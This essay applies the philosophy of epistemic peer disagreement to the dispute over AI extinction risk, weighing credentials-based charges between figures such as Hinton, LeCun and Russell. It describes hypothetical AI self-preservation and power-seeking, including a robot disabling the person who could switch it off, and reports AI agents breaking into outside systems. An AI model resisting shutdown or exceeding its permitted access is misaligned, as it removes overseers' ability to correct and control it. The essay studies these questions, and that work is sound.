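# Mutual denial of peerhood in disputes about AI risk

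## What it means to treat an opponent as a peer, and who the parties are

People with strong credentials disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, and many of them also deny that their opponents are in a position to judge. Some who dismiss the risk say that those who worry about it have never built the systems they fear, while some who worry say that their opponents have never understood the argument. Both camps also explain the opposing view by who enters the field or who pays the people in it. In each case, they are refusing to treat the other side as what philosophers call "epistemic peers", people about as likely as oneself to be right.

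The dispute reached newspaper readers in a stark form in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems' goals in line with human ones, put the chance above 10% within a decade, as Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported. On 9 September the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who holds a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about that figure. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, though he thought it "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1%, a remark that appears in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within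 10 Years?*

A week later Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, rejected such scenarios before an audience at Sciences Po in Paris (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as not worried "at all". Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. A reader trying to follow the most eminent expert would therefore have found two conflicting answers. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that media coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

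### Two diners and one bill

The standard example in the philosophy of disagreement is a dispute over a restaurant bill. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagined five friends who agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this for years and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks the first diner should lower his confidence in $43 until the two answers seem about equally likely.

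The diners are epistemic peers on this question because each is about as likely as the other to be right, judged before their disagreement is taken into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) uses a case about climate change to distinguish two senses of "peer". Someone sure that the planet is warming may think that Taylor, who knows the same facts, is just as likely as he is to judge the question correctly. But he also thinks that if Taylor turned out to deny the warming, there would be a 95% chance that Taylor was the one in error. Taylor is therefore his "likelihood peer" but not his "conditional peer". A sceptic about AI risk can take the same attitude to a well-read colleague, treating her as a peer only as long as she agrees. The likelihood sense is the useful one for this dispute because it requires rating the person before counting the disagreement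 against her.

Peers need not resemble each other. According to the encyclopedia, how well placed someone is to answer a question depends on factors such as ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias, and an advantage in one can offset a deficit in another. An engineer and a philosopher could therefore be peers on the extinction question even if each knew a great deal that the other did not.

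Discounting a person's opinion means giving it less weight than a peer's. This can greatly reduce how much a disagreement lowers one's confidence. Suppose that each diner gets nine sums in ten right and that they make mistakes independently. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 9%, the chance of the reverse is also 9%, and the chance that both are wrong in different ways is at most 1%. When they disagree, the first diner's confidence in $43 should therefore fall from 90% to about 47%. If he instead believes that his friend gets only six sums in ten right, the same disagreement should lower his confidence only to 78%.

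Conciliationism is the view that learning that a peer disagrees should move your confidence towards theirs, because other people's conclusions serve as a check on your own reasoning. The right adjustment is not always an average. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen describes someone who reaches 92% confidence in a claim and then learns that a peer, thinking separately, reached 91%. The near-match is a sign that neither has blundered, so the first person should probably go a little above 92%.

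That check is worthless if one can ignore it at will, so conciliationists usually add a principle called Independence, which requires that grounds for discounting someone not rest on the reasoning in dispute. The first diner may discount his friend because she is on her fourth glass of wine, but not because the answer is $43 and she got $45. Christensen points out that an amateur who could freely use the second kind of ground could dismiss any number of experts simply by noting that each was mistaken. A circular discount is one whose only ground is that the other person rejects the disputed conclusion or the reasoning for it. Circular discounts may be hard to avoid in practice because, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued, opponents in a complex dispute often differ on so many related questions that neither considered the other a peer to begin with.

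One of several objections to conciliationism comes from Thomas Kelly, and Christensen discusses it at length. Kelly imagines two peers whose evidence in fact supports 20% confidence in some claim. One arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. If both move to 50%, the person who reasoned well has given up a correct answer because the other reasoned badly. Christensen replies that conciliationism covers only the response to one piece of evidence, the peer's dissent. The person who started at 80% still has the original evidence against him and is still at fault for misreading it. Not everyone accepts this reply. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, a recent defence of the view, Justin acknowledges that it has met severe criticism and that someone has already written its "obituary".

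Philosophers who favour holding firm agree with conciliationists that the right response to an opponent depends on her intelligence, diligence, familiarity with the evidence and freedom from bias. They disagree about whether one may also use one's own reasoning about the disputed question to rate her.

### Why both sides have a motive to deny it

If conciliationism is right, a person who is confident that AI will or won't cause extinction cannot stay that confident after admitting that the other side includes peers. *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement*, a 2012 paper, summarizes the conciliatory rule as moving towards a peer's view in proportion to how much one trusts them. Someone who wants to keep their view can therefore do so by trusting the other side less, and "peer-demotion" is a fair name for that. The subtitle of King (2012), in *Disagreement*, is "a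 good peer is hard to find", and people in a heated argument have a strong motive to believe this.

Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance, another gives it 0.4%, and each accepts the other as a peer. A plain average puts both at 5.2%, which roughly halves the first figure and multiplies the second by thirteen. A geometric average, which treats ratios evenly, puts both at 2%, so each person moves by a factor of five. Conciliationism does not settle which average to use, or whether to use one at all. But either average moves both people far from their original estimates, which makes denying peerhood attractive to the concerned and the unconcerned alike.

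Someone with a motive to deny that an opponent is a peer may still be right. A diner who wants to be right about the bill may also have seen his friend drink the whole bottle. But the diners can judge each other by years of earlier bills, each checked with a calculator. The parties to the AI dispute have no earlier cases of superhuman machines to compare, so they judge each other by indirect signs. Their familiar accusations match the encyclopedia's list fairly well. "You have never trained a model" is a charge about background knowledge, "you have not understood the argument" is about the evidence someone has considered, and "look who funds you" is about bias.

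### The argument they disagree about

The case for worry has many versions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an influential one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a far more pessimistic one in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These versions share a core argument with five steps.

1. Developers build systems far more capable than people at most of the work that gives people control over the world, such as research, planning, persuasion and writing software. The claim is about performance. It does not require that the systems be conscious or think as humans do.

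2. These systems pursue goals, in the sense that they choose actions for their effects and try another route when one fails. Companies have a commercial reason to build them this way, because a system that can finish a job by itself is worth more than one that only answers questions.

3. The goals are not the ones the developers intended. Training rewards behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour: a system that wants to do the task well and a system that wants a high score from its grader may act identically in every test. The difference shows only when circumstances change.

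4. The systems seek power. The reason offered is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In Bostrom's best-known illustration a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips has reason to acquire materials without limit and to prevent anyone from switching it off, since either failure would mean fewer paper clips.

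5. People fail to stop them. They may notice too late, or lose a contest against something better at planning than they are, or keep the systems running because a competitor would otherwise get ahead. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Someone who gives every step a 63% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, ends up at about 10%. Someone who gives every step 33% ends up at about 0.4%. A twofold difference at each step becomes a twenty-five-fold difference at the end, which may partly explain why the two sides' final numbers (often called "P(doom)") are so far apart. Few people arrive at their figure by this multiplication, though, and many sceptics reject one step outright.

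LeCun objects to the first and fifth steps. At Sciences Po he said that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are very limited and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His objection to the first step applies only to the current method, since he is developing a rival design that he hopes will understand the physical world. His comments to Forlini bear on the fifth step. Asked about recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, he blamed "leaky" test environments and called the incidents "totally preventable". Hinton emphasizes the third step. He told the BBC that an advanced system could get rid of us in countless ways if it wanted to, so the task is to design it so that it won't want to.

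### Who the parties are

The people in this dispute differ in their opinions and in the work they do. The concerned give AI catastrophe a substantial probability, and the sceptics give it a very low one. Practitioners build, train or study machine learning systems hands-on, while risk theorists work mainly on the argument about how advanced AI could go wrong. Practitioners and risk theorists both include concerned people and sceptics, so you can't infer someone's opinion from their work.

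Hinton is a concerned practitioner who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since. LeCun, a sceptical practitioner with comparable credentials, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own AI company. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a concerned theorist whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The sceptical theorist is the hardest party to find, perhaps because people who find an argument unconvincing seldom make a career of it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's institute for AI ethics and the author of a recent book on prediction, comes close. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she compares two sets of forecasts. Nine "expert forecasters" gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A group of 89 superforecasters (people with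 a record of unusually accurate predictions) and other experts gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by the end of this century. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably nearer the truth, but also that the spread shows "we are clueless". Her doubts are therefore as much about forecasting as about any of the five steps, which are not her main work.

A third label, insider, applies to present or former employees of companies that train the most capable models. People with either of the other two labels can also be insiders. Hubinger and Coxon are both insiders.

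By the autumn of 2026, the parties could no longer be divided into worried theorists and calm builders, a division that had seemed adequate for much of the past decade but was never quite accurate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was calling for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, backed the call. The TechCentral.ie column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* groups fear of AI with the old panics over "grey goo" and "Frankenfoods", but concedes that alarms from AI's own architects are "a genuinely new development". Some sceptics now complain that they are the outsiders. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists listen wide-eyed to people in the industry, while critics outside it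 get either no hearing or a place in the "sceptics box".

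## The charge that risk theorists lack hands-on machine learning experience

The roboticist Rodney Brooks directed AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for ten years and co-founded the robot vacuum cleaner company iRobot. In a lecture at Oxford, Brooks (2018) pointed out how little some of the best-known people who feared that superintelligent machines would kill everyone had to do with AI. Martin Rees was an astronomer. Another was an MIT physics professor who had never given a talk there on AI or computer science. Elon Musk had expected robots to build his cars, which Brooks said proved "a little beyond" them. Brooks made the charge more directly in an interview with TechCrunch that El Cronista reported. He said that the people raising the alarm did not work in AI, and that those who did knew how hard it was to get anything working on a commercial scale.

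Lack of hands-on experience is a better reason to discount a risk theorist than the complaint that they are wrong. The charge satisfies Independence, because you can find out whether someone has ever trained a model without first deciding whether AI is dangerous. It may still be irrelevant, because how much less weight a theorist deserves depends on how much hands-on experience improves judgement about extinction, and that question concerns machines that nobody has built.

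### What people learn by building

Some of what engineers know never gets into papers. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None had managed it from written sources alone, and every successful team had been in contact with someone who had already built one. LeCun makes a similar point in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He said that fifty experienced engineers with exact instructions for a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked. He was explaining why a chatbot's advice wouldn't enable anyone to make a chemical weapon, but the point also counts against disaster stories in which a machine is supposedly clever enough to skip the failures and go from an idea to a working technology in days.

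Practitioners also see how oddly their systems fail. Brooks told WBUR (2016) that when a person does something well, we have a fairly good idea of what else they can do, but that the same inference can fail for a computer. Chess grandmasters are usually good at coaching weaker players, whereas the programs that outplayed them could only label a move as best or not best. LeCun and Manyika discuss the same weakness in language models in *Learning Abstractions* (2026). Developers fine-tune a model on common questions, but the uncommon ones are endless, and a system that seemed "amazingly smart" can suddenly look "totally stupid" when asked one. Someone who has watched this happen many times will be slow to infer general competence from an impressive demonstration.

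Hands-on experience also shows which extrapolations fail. LeCun spent at least ten years training systems to predict what comes next in a video, hoping they would learn how the physical world works. Prediction turned out to be much easier with text, where a system chooses from a finite list of words, than with video, where nobody knows how to assign probabilities to all the possible next frames. General reasoning about intelligence would probably not have revealed this difference.

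Another complaint from practitioners is that the theory is out of date because it describes a kind of machine that was never built. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out years before the first chatbots based on large language models. Many of its examples feature a machine that pursues one explicit final goal ingeniously, without regard for what its makers meant. In one, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Developers instead train today's chatbots to predict text and then adjust them using human ratings. Nobody writes a final goal into these systems, and they usually understand what a request to cheer someone up means.

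Theorists answer that understanding what people meant is different from wanting it, a distinction Bostrom himself drew in 2014. The third step of the core argument, that training can produce goals the developers did not intend, also does not depend on anyone writing a goal down. LeCun is poorly placed to make this complaint, because his own confidence rests on a theory about systems that do not exist. On the podcast he agreed that language models are not controllable. He put his confidence in "objective-driven" AI, a design he is still trying to make work, which would produce each answer by optimizing towards an objective with guardrails, such as obeying humans. That design is closer to the machine in Bostrom's book than today's chatbots are.

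### The comparison with aircraft

When a researcher left OpenAI in 2024 and wrote that we urgently need to learn how to control machines much smarter than people, LeCun replied that we should first have "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat (Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). The rest of his reply, reposted in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, compared the researcher to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on the control of large, near-supersonic passenger aircraft. It would have been hard to make such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed. This may be the best argument for hands-on practice, because it implies that nobody, however experienced, can yet work productively on the problem that risk theorists study.

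LeCun told the podcast that turbojets became reliable through decades of fine-tuning, without any general principle of turbojet safety. He added that manufacturers have no separate safety group, since a better engine is also a safer one. This second claim is doubtful, because regulators certify every engine design before it carries passengers, but his main point doesn't depend on it.

Practitioners were still using the comparison in October 2026. On 12 October, LeCun said in Seoul that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Ten days later Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research group, told a conference in New Delhi that people cannot control aircraft perfectly but have learned to control them "pretty well" by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. He said AI is now in the middle of that process.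 NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) also quotes him as calling talk of wiping out humanity ridiculous "because technology just doesn't work that way".

Repeated fixing works when people can investigate each failure and build a corrected version. People worried about AI risk fear a failure that leaves nobody able to do so. LeCun called it "ridiculous" to think that getting the guardrails slightly wrong would kill us. One reason is that he expects machines about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot to come first, with developers improving the guardrails at each stage. He also expects many groups to build many systems, so that well-behaved ones can counter any that go rogue.

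If early failures are small and resemble later ones, engineering is the right model and engineers are the right people to ask. But a system might behave well while people can correct it and badly afterwards, so a good record with earlier versions would be misleading. Someone who has trained models for years has learned how to fix failures that have appeared, but has not obviously learned whether the worst failure will appear early and in a mild form.

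### The 2016 poll of AI fellows

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by asking practitioners. His September 2016 article in MIT Technology Review was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", and its subtitle appealed to "the people who should really know". These people were fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which awards fellowships to researchers with a long record of significant work in the field.

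AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the association sent 193 fellows a single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty replied. None chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

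Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll and was surprised to be counted among those who saw no threat. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing but not about danger. His data would equally have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. They added that many people expect serious climate damage to be more than 25 years away, and that nobody takes this as a reason to ignore it.

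Bostrom, by contrast, had asked about danger. He had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 answered, so this poll was not much of a guide to the profession either. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, a fuller comparison by Dafoe and Russell found that the two surveys had similar results.

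In a response published in November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he and his critics agreed that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk. They also seem to have tacitly agreed that the data to collect were the opinions of AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell defended a philosopher's argument partly by showing that prominent practitioners shared his concern.

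Etzioni's inference from "not soon" to "not a threat" was common. After Musk warned American governors about AI, the computer scientist Toby Walsh told Discover, in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that the problem needed no immediate attention because most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed expected human-level machines to take at least 50 more years. He also expected a "healthy research community" to have worked out the necessary safeguards by then, which depended on people taking the problem seriously well before the machines existed.

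Etzioni later named the warning signs that should cause worry, which was more useful than polling. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on his article, lists machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success at limited versions of the Turing test. Language models have since mastered one such version, the Winograd schema, a short puzzle about what a pronoun refers to. Unlike a job title, a list like this lets other people check a practitioner's judgement against events.

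### Which kind of expertise a forecast needs

Collins and Robert Evans later distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as running an experiment or training a model. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. To acquire it, people need to go beyond reading and spend a long time talking with practitioners, who correct their mistakes.

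Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven could not tell and two picked Collins. In related experiments, colour-blind people were good at passing as people with normal colour vision, having heard others talk about colour all their lives.

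Nobody has contributory expertise in building superintelligent machines. Brooks has it in robotics and LeCun in machine vision, and each applies it to a neighbouring subject when he predicts what far more capable systems will do. Collins and Evans call this "referred" expertise. Its value depends on how similar the two subjects are, which is part of what the parties disagree about.

Interactional expertise is a more reasonable requirement. A theorist needs enough of it to know what current systems can do and to notice when a premise is out of date. The charge then becomes that a particular theorist cannot follow a technical discussion, which is serious if true, but critics would have to show it person by person. A philosopher who talks to machine learning researchers every week might pass Collins's test, while an astronomer who has read one book probably would not. Nobody appears to have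 given risk theorists this test.

### Builders who worry

Hinton and Bengio have as much contributory expertise in machine learning as anyone alive. Hinton's work helped make it practical to train neural networks. LeCun recalls in his conversation with Manyika that Bengio's laboratory got the field to notice the attention mechanisms that today's language models use. Both men are deeply concerned about AI risk, so a lack of hands-on experience cannot explain such concern in general.

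Hinton even accepts the part of the argument that practitioners most often dismiss as armchair theory. According to NDTV Profit, he warned in September 2026 that an AI system could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even without a malicious person directing it. This is close to instrumental convergence. He did not start out worried, but seeing what recent systems could do increased his concern. In 2023 he told the New York Times that he had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so.

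Some AI builders were concerned well before Hinton spoke out. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered one sceptic's list of unworried experts with a list of prominent researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term leap in machine intelligence. Dafoe and Russell name Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who pointed to the danger. Even Brooks, at the end of his own list in Oxford, apologized to a "Stuart" in the audience (presumably Russell) for leaving him out, and admitted omitting Turing too.

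These cases refute the claim that only outsiders worry, but inexperience could still make people more worried on average. Testing that would take surveys, such as Severin Field's, which asks what AI experts know about safety arguments. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a Washington State broadcaster, that the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gives "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone. The published medians are 5% or 10% depending on the wording, and people who care about the subject may be more likely to answer. Still, either figure would be surprising if working in the field normally removed the worry.

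Sceptics can reply that being good at building something doesn't make a person good at predicting what it will do to the world. Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

The milder version has some support. Brooks told his Oxford audience that in the 1960s and 1970s Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of the field, expected human-level intelligence within about a decade. Eminent people also err in the other direction. Dafoe and Russell cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. LeCun had advocated the training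 method behind language models for years, but he admits in LeCun and Manyika that he did not expect it to succeed mainly with language. Anecdotes like these prove little, since people remember an expert's blunders better than their correct guesses, but they make it hard to treat a distinguished career as evidence of foresight.

This reply applies to LeCun and Ng as much as to Hinton. If Hinton learned nothing about the future from building neural networks, LeCun's career gives us no reason to be calm. The original charge also fails, because if experience doesn't improve forecasts, a lack of it doesn't make them worse. Ball can accept this, since he discounts the whole industry, but a sceptic can't consistently dismiss Bostrom for lacking experience building these systems and Hinton for having only that experience.

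A more defensible position is that some technical knowledge protects a forecaster from basic errors, but further knowledge adds little. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng would all have more than enough, so their disagreement must have some other source. Theorists with real interactional expertise would also have enough.

### What experience of present systems can settle

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic about extinction in the near future, sorted Coxon's public statements in a way that others could imitate. Some of what Coxon says is true and some is speculative, according to Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, and some of it lies outside his expertise. After about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he can testify to what people there think. (Whether employees also know more about the danger than outsiders is a separate question.)

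The sceptical practitioners' claims can be sorted in the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Ng said that what happened came down to "engineering problems to be solved". LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what their operators asked, and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. These are claims about existing systems, and people who build such systems are well placed to make them. But if LeCun is right about the laboratories, people can know how to train a model without knowing how to contain it. His diagnosis is also less reassuring than he makes it sound, because Dafoe and Russell had said the danger lies in machines that pursue the objectives people give them more cleverly than those people can foresee.

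In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. Practical experience is good evidence for both statements. Few theorists would dispute the first, because their claim is conditional. Scher, for example, claims that things would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built superintelligent AI with current methods and understanding, and this could be true even if LeCun is right about current AI.

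LeCun then added that no system could suddenly appear and dominate humanity, because AI advances gradually and in many areas. That is a forecast about machines that do not exist, and no one has shown that practitioners are better than other informed people at making such forecasts.

*Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that in 2023 Ng told a United States Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. Hubinger's figure for a single decade is at least a million times higher. Even if Ng were 99.9% sure that the lessons of ordinary engineering carry over to machines smarter than people, and put the risk at only 1% otherwise, his remaining doubt alone would contribute one chance in 100,000, a hundred times his total. To reach one in 10 million he has to be far more than 99.9% sure, and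 it is hard to see what work on present systems could justify even 99.9%.

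## The charge that sceptics have not understood the argument

If work on present systems can't justify a figure as low as Ng's, the concerned can readily explain his confidence by saying he hasn't understood the argument. Hinton came close to saying this about everyone who is calm. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he told an audience at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025, "If you sleep well tonight, you may not have understood this lecture."

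He presumably meant it partly as a joke. Taken literally, it would be a circular discount, because the only sign of misunderstanding is that the listener isn't worried. The charge is better when it rests on a sceptic attributing to the theorists a claim they never made. That is a misunderstanding whether or not the theorists are right, and anyone can check it by comparing what each side wrote, so this version satisfies Independence.

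### The case for the charge

People who make the charge start by distinguishing building a system from reasoning about what a much stronger one would do. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argued that we could no more switch off a superintelligent machine than beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". AlphaGo's developers knew how they had trained it, and they couldn't have beaten it either. The core argument is about what a system would do to reach an objective if it could find better ways to do so than people can, and years of training networks don't answer that question.

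Many published dismissals also fail to address the argument. Russell collected some from articles and conferences in 2019, including the claims that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none will, and that nothing physical can be infinite, including intelligence. He complained that a great deal of effort had gone into "various forms of denial". In *Human Compatible*, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he allowed that there might be reasonable objections to the view that poorly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk, but wrote that he had "yet to see such an objection".

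Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares make a similar complaint in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book. They write that many eminent scientists are gravely concerned while others "wave the concerns aside" without much counterargument. But they also tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves and to treat any explanation of why experts disagree as an afterthought.

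Both complaints are too sweeping. Russell's sentence is about poorly designed machines, and a sceptic can accept it while thinking that developers will design machines well, which is roughly LeCun's position. In his own article, Russell also answers an objection from Brooks that addresses a premise of the argument, so Brooks was not in denial, whether or not he was right. The premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Brooks replied that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell answers that it could understand them perfectly well and not count them as problems, just as a self-driving car doesn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 when it becomes a better driver.

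### The urge to dominate

The most commonly cited example of this misunderstanding is the objection that a machine would have no wish to rule anyone. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, wrote that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate each other. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, he quoted its line that intelligence no more creates a drive for domination than horns do.

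Instrumental convergence doesn't need such a drive. Crawford (2023) traces the idea to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Omohundro called the subgoals "basic drives", which probably added to the confusion, since the word suggests exactly the instincts that Pinker and LeCun deny.

Russell replied to LeCun with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that the best plan for fetching the coffee is always to press the button, and that this requires no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange that followed, which is unusually good evidence of what each participant understood.

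Russell's proof can be written in simple algebra. Let a delivered coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the person switches off a robot that leaves them alone. Let *q* be the chance that pressing the button backfires and the coffee never arrives, for example because other people retaliate. Let *c* be any penalty, measured in coffees, that the designers attach to harming a person. On average, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p* and pressing the button is worth 1 − *q* − *c*, so the robot should press the button whenever *p* is greater than *q* + *c*. Russell set *q* and *c* to zero, so even a one-in-a-million chance of being switched off was enough for the robot to press it.

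Zador's objection was about *q*. He wrote that killing people is risky for a robot unless it is omnipotent, because they may retaliate or build robots solely to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot, he added, would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that Zador was changing the example and that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. LeCun's main objection was about *c*. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, also asked why anyone would build a machine that wasn't aligned with human values.

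Richard Mallah, who took Russell's side, replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. Russell added that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time. He said Facebook had maximized clicks and stopped because that was the wrong objective. LeCun thought this showed that such mistakes get corrected, since the company noticed the bad effects and changed the objective.

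All of them could have accepted the inequality. They disagreed about how large *q* and *c* would be in real machines, and therefore about the third and fifth steps of the core argument. LeCun had also described the argument correctly before he rejected it, saying that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so it will acquire self-preservation as a subgoal. "It's not that I don't understand it," he wrote. He was annoyed because Russell had told Vanity Fair that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms".

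The charge therefore fits the line about horns, which answers a claim that Russell did not make, but it doesn't fit LeCun. He understood instrumental convergence, though a reader of the article could easily conclude that he didn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares recall LeCun saying in 2023 that companies would never connect hard-to-steer systems to the internet and let them do whatever they want (*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, If Anyone Builds It). People have since done roughly that, for instance with Truth Terminal, a chatbot that ran in a loop and posted freely on Twitter. Truth Terminal was too weak to endanger anyone, so it is better evidence about developers' caution than about the likelihood of catastrophe.

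Alex Turner, who has proved some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, thinks neither side came out of the exchange well. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, he says he often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he thinks that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and doubts that anyone significantly changed their mind.

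### Not hearing, misunderstanding and rejecting

Someone who doesn't accept an argument may never have heard it, may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and rejected it. Only the first two are failures of knowledge, and they call for different remedies. An introduction to the argument would help someone who has never heard it, but someone who has misunderstood it may have read several already. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a survey to try to measure whether many AI experts have never heard the argument.

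People who make the charge often don't distinguish these cases. In 2022 Pinker debated the future of AI with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an alpha male's lust for domination. Readers on a forum for AI safety research, some of them admirers of his books, discussed the debate. One was sad that Pinker had spent years arguing about AI without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another thought he hadn't understood the other side. A third suggested that he might never have read about the idea, and wondered which introduction to send him. But someone also remembered that Russell had explained it to him in an earlier podcast debate. If so, Pinker had already heard the argument, and sending him an introduction would not have helped. The readers seem not to have seriously considered that he might have understood Russell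 and been unconvinced, although his remark about domination gave them little reason to.

Some sceptics have clearly understood the argument and rejected it. In the Human Progress essay *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, a sceptic explains instrumental convergence as well as its supporters do. He says that it requires "no malice, no lust for power, no emotions at all", only reasoning from ends to means. He objects to the word "goal". He argues that an animal's goals persist in every situation because evolution selected for survival, whereas a chess program has a goal only within a game and won't resist being unplugged one move before checkmate. He says developers should give every system goals like the chess program's, which apply only while it is running and which new instructions can always override.

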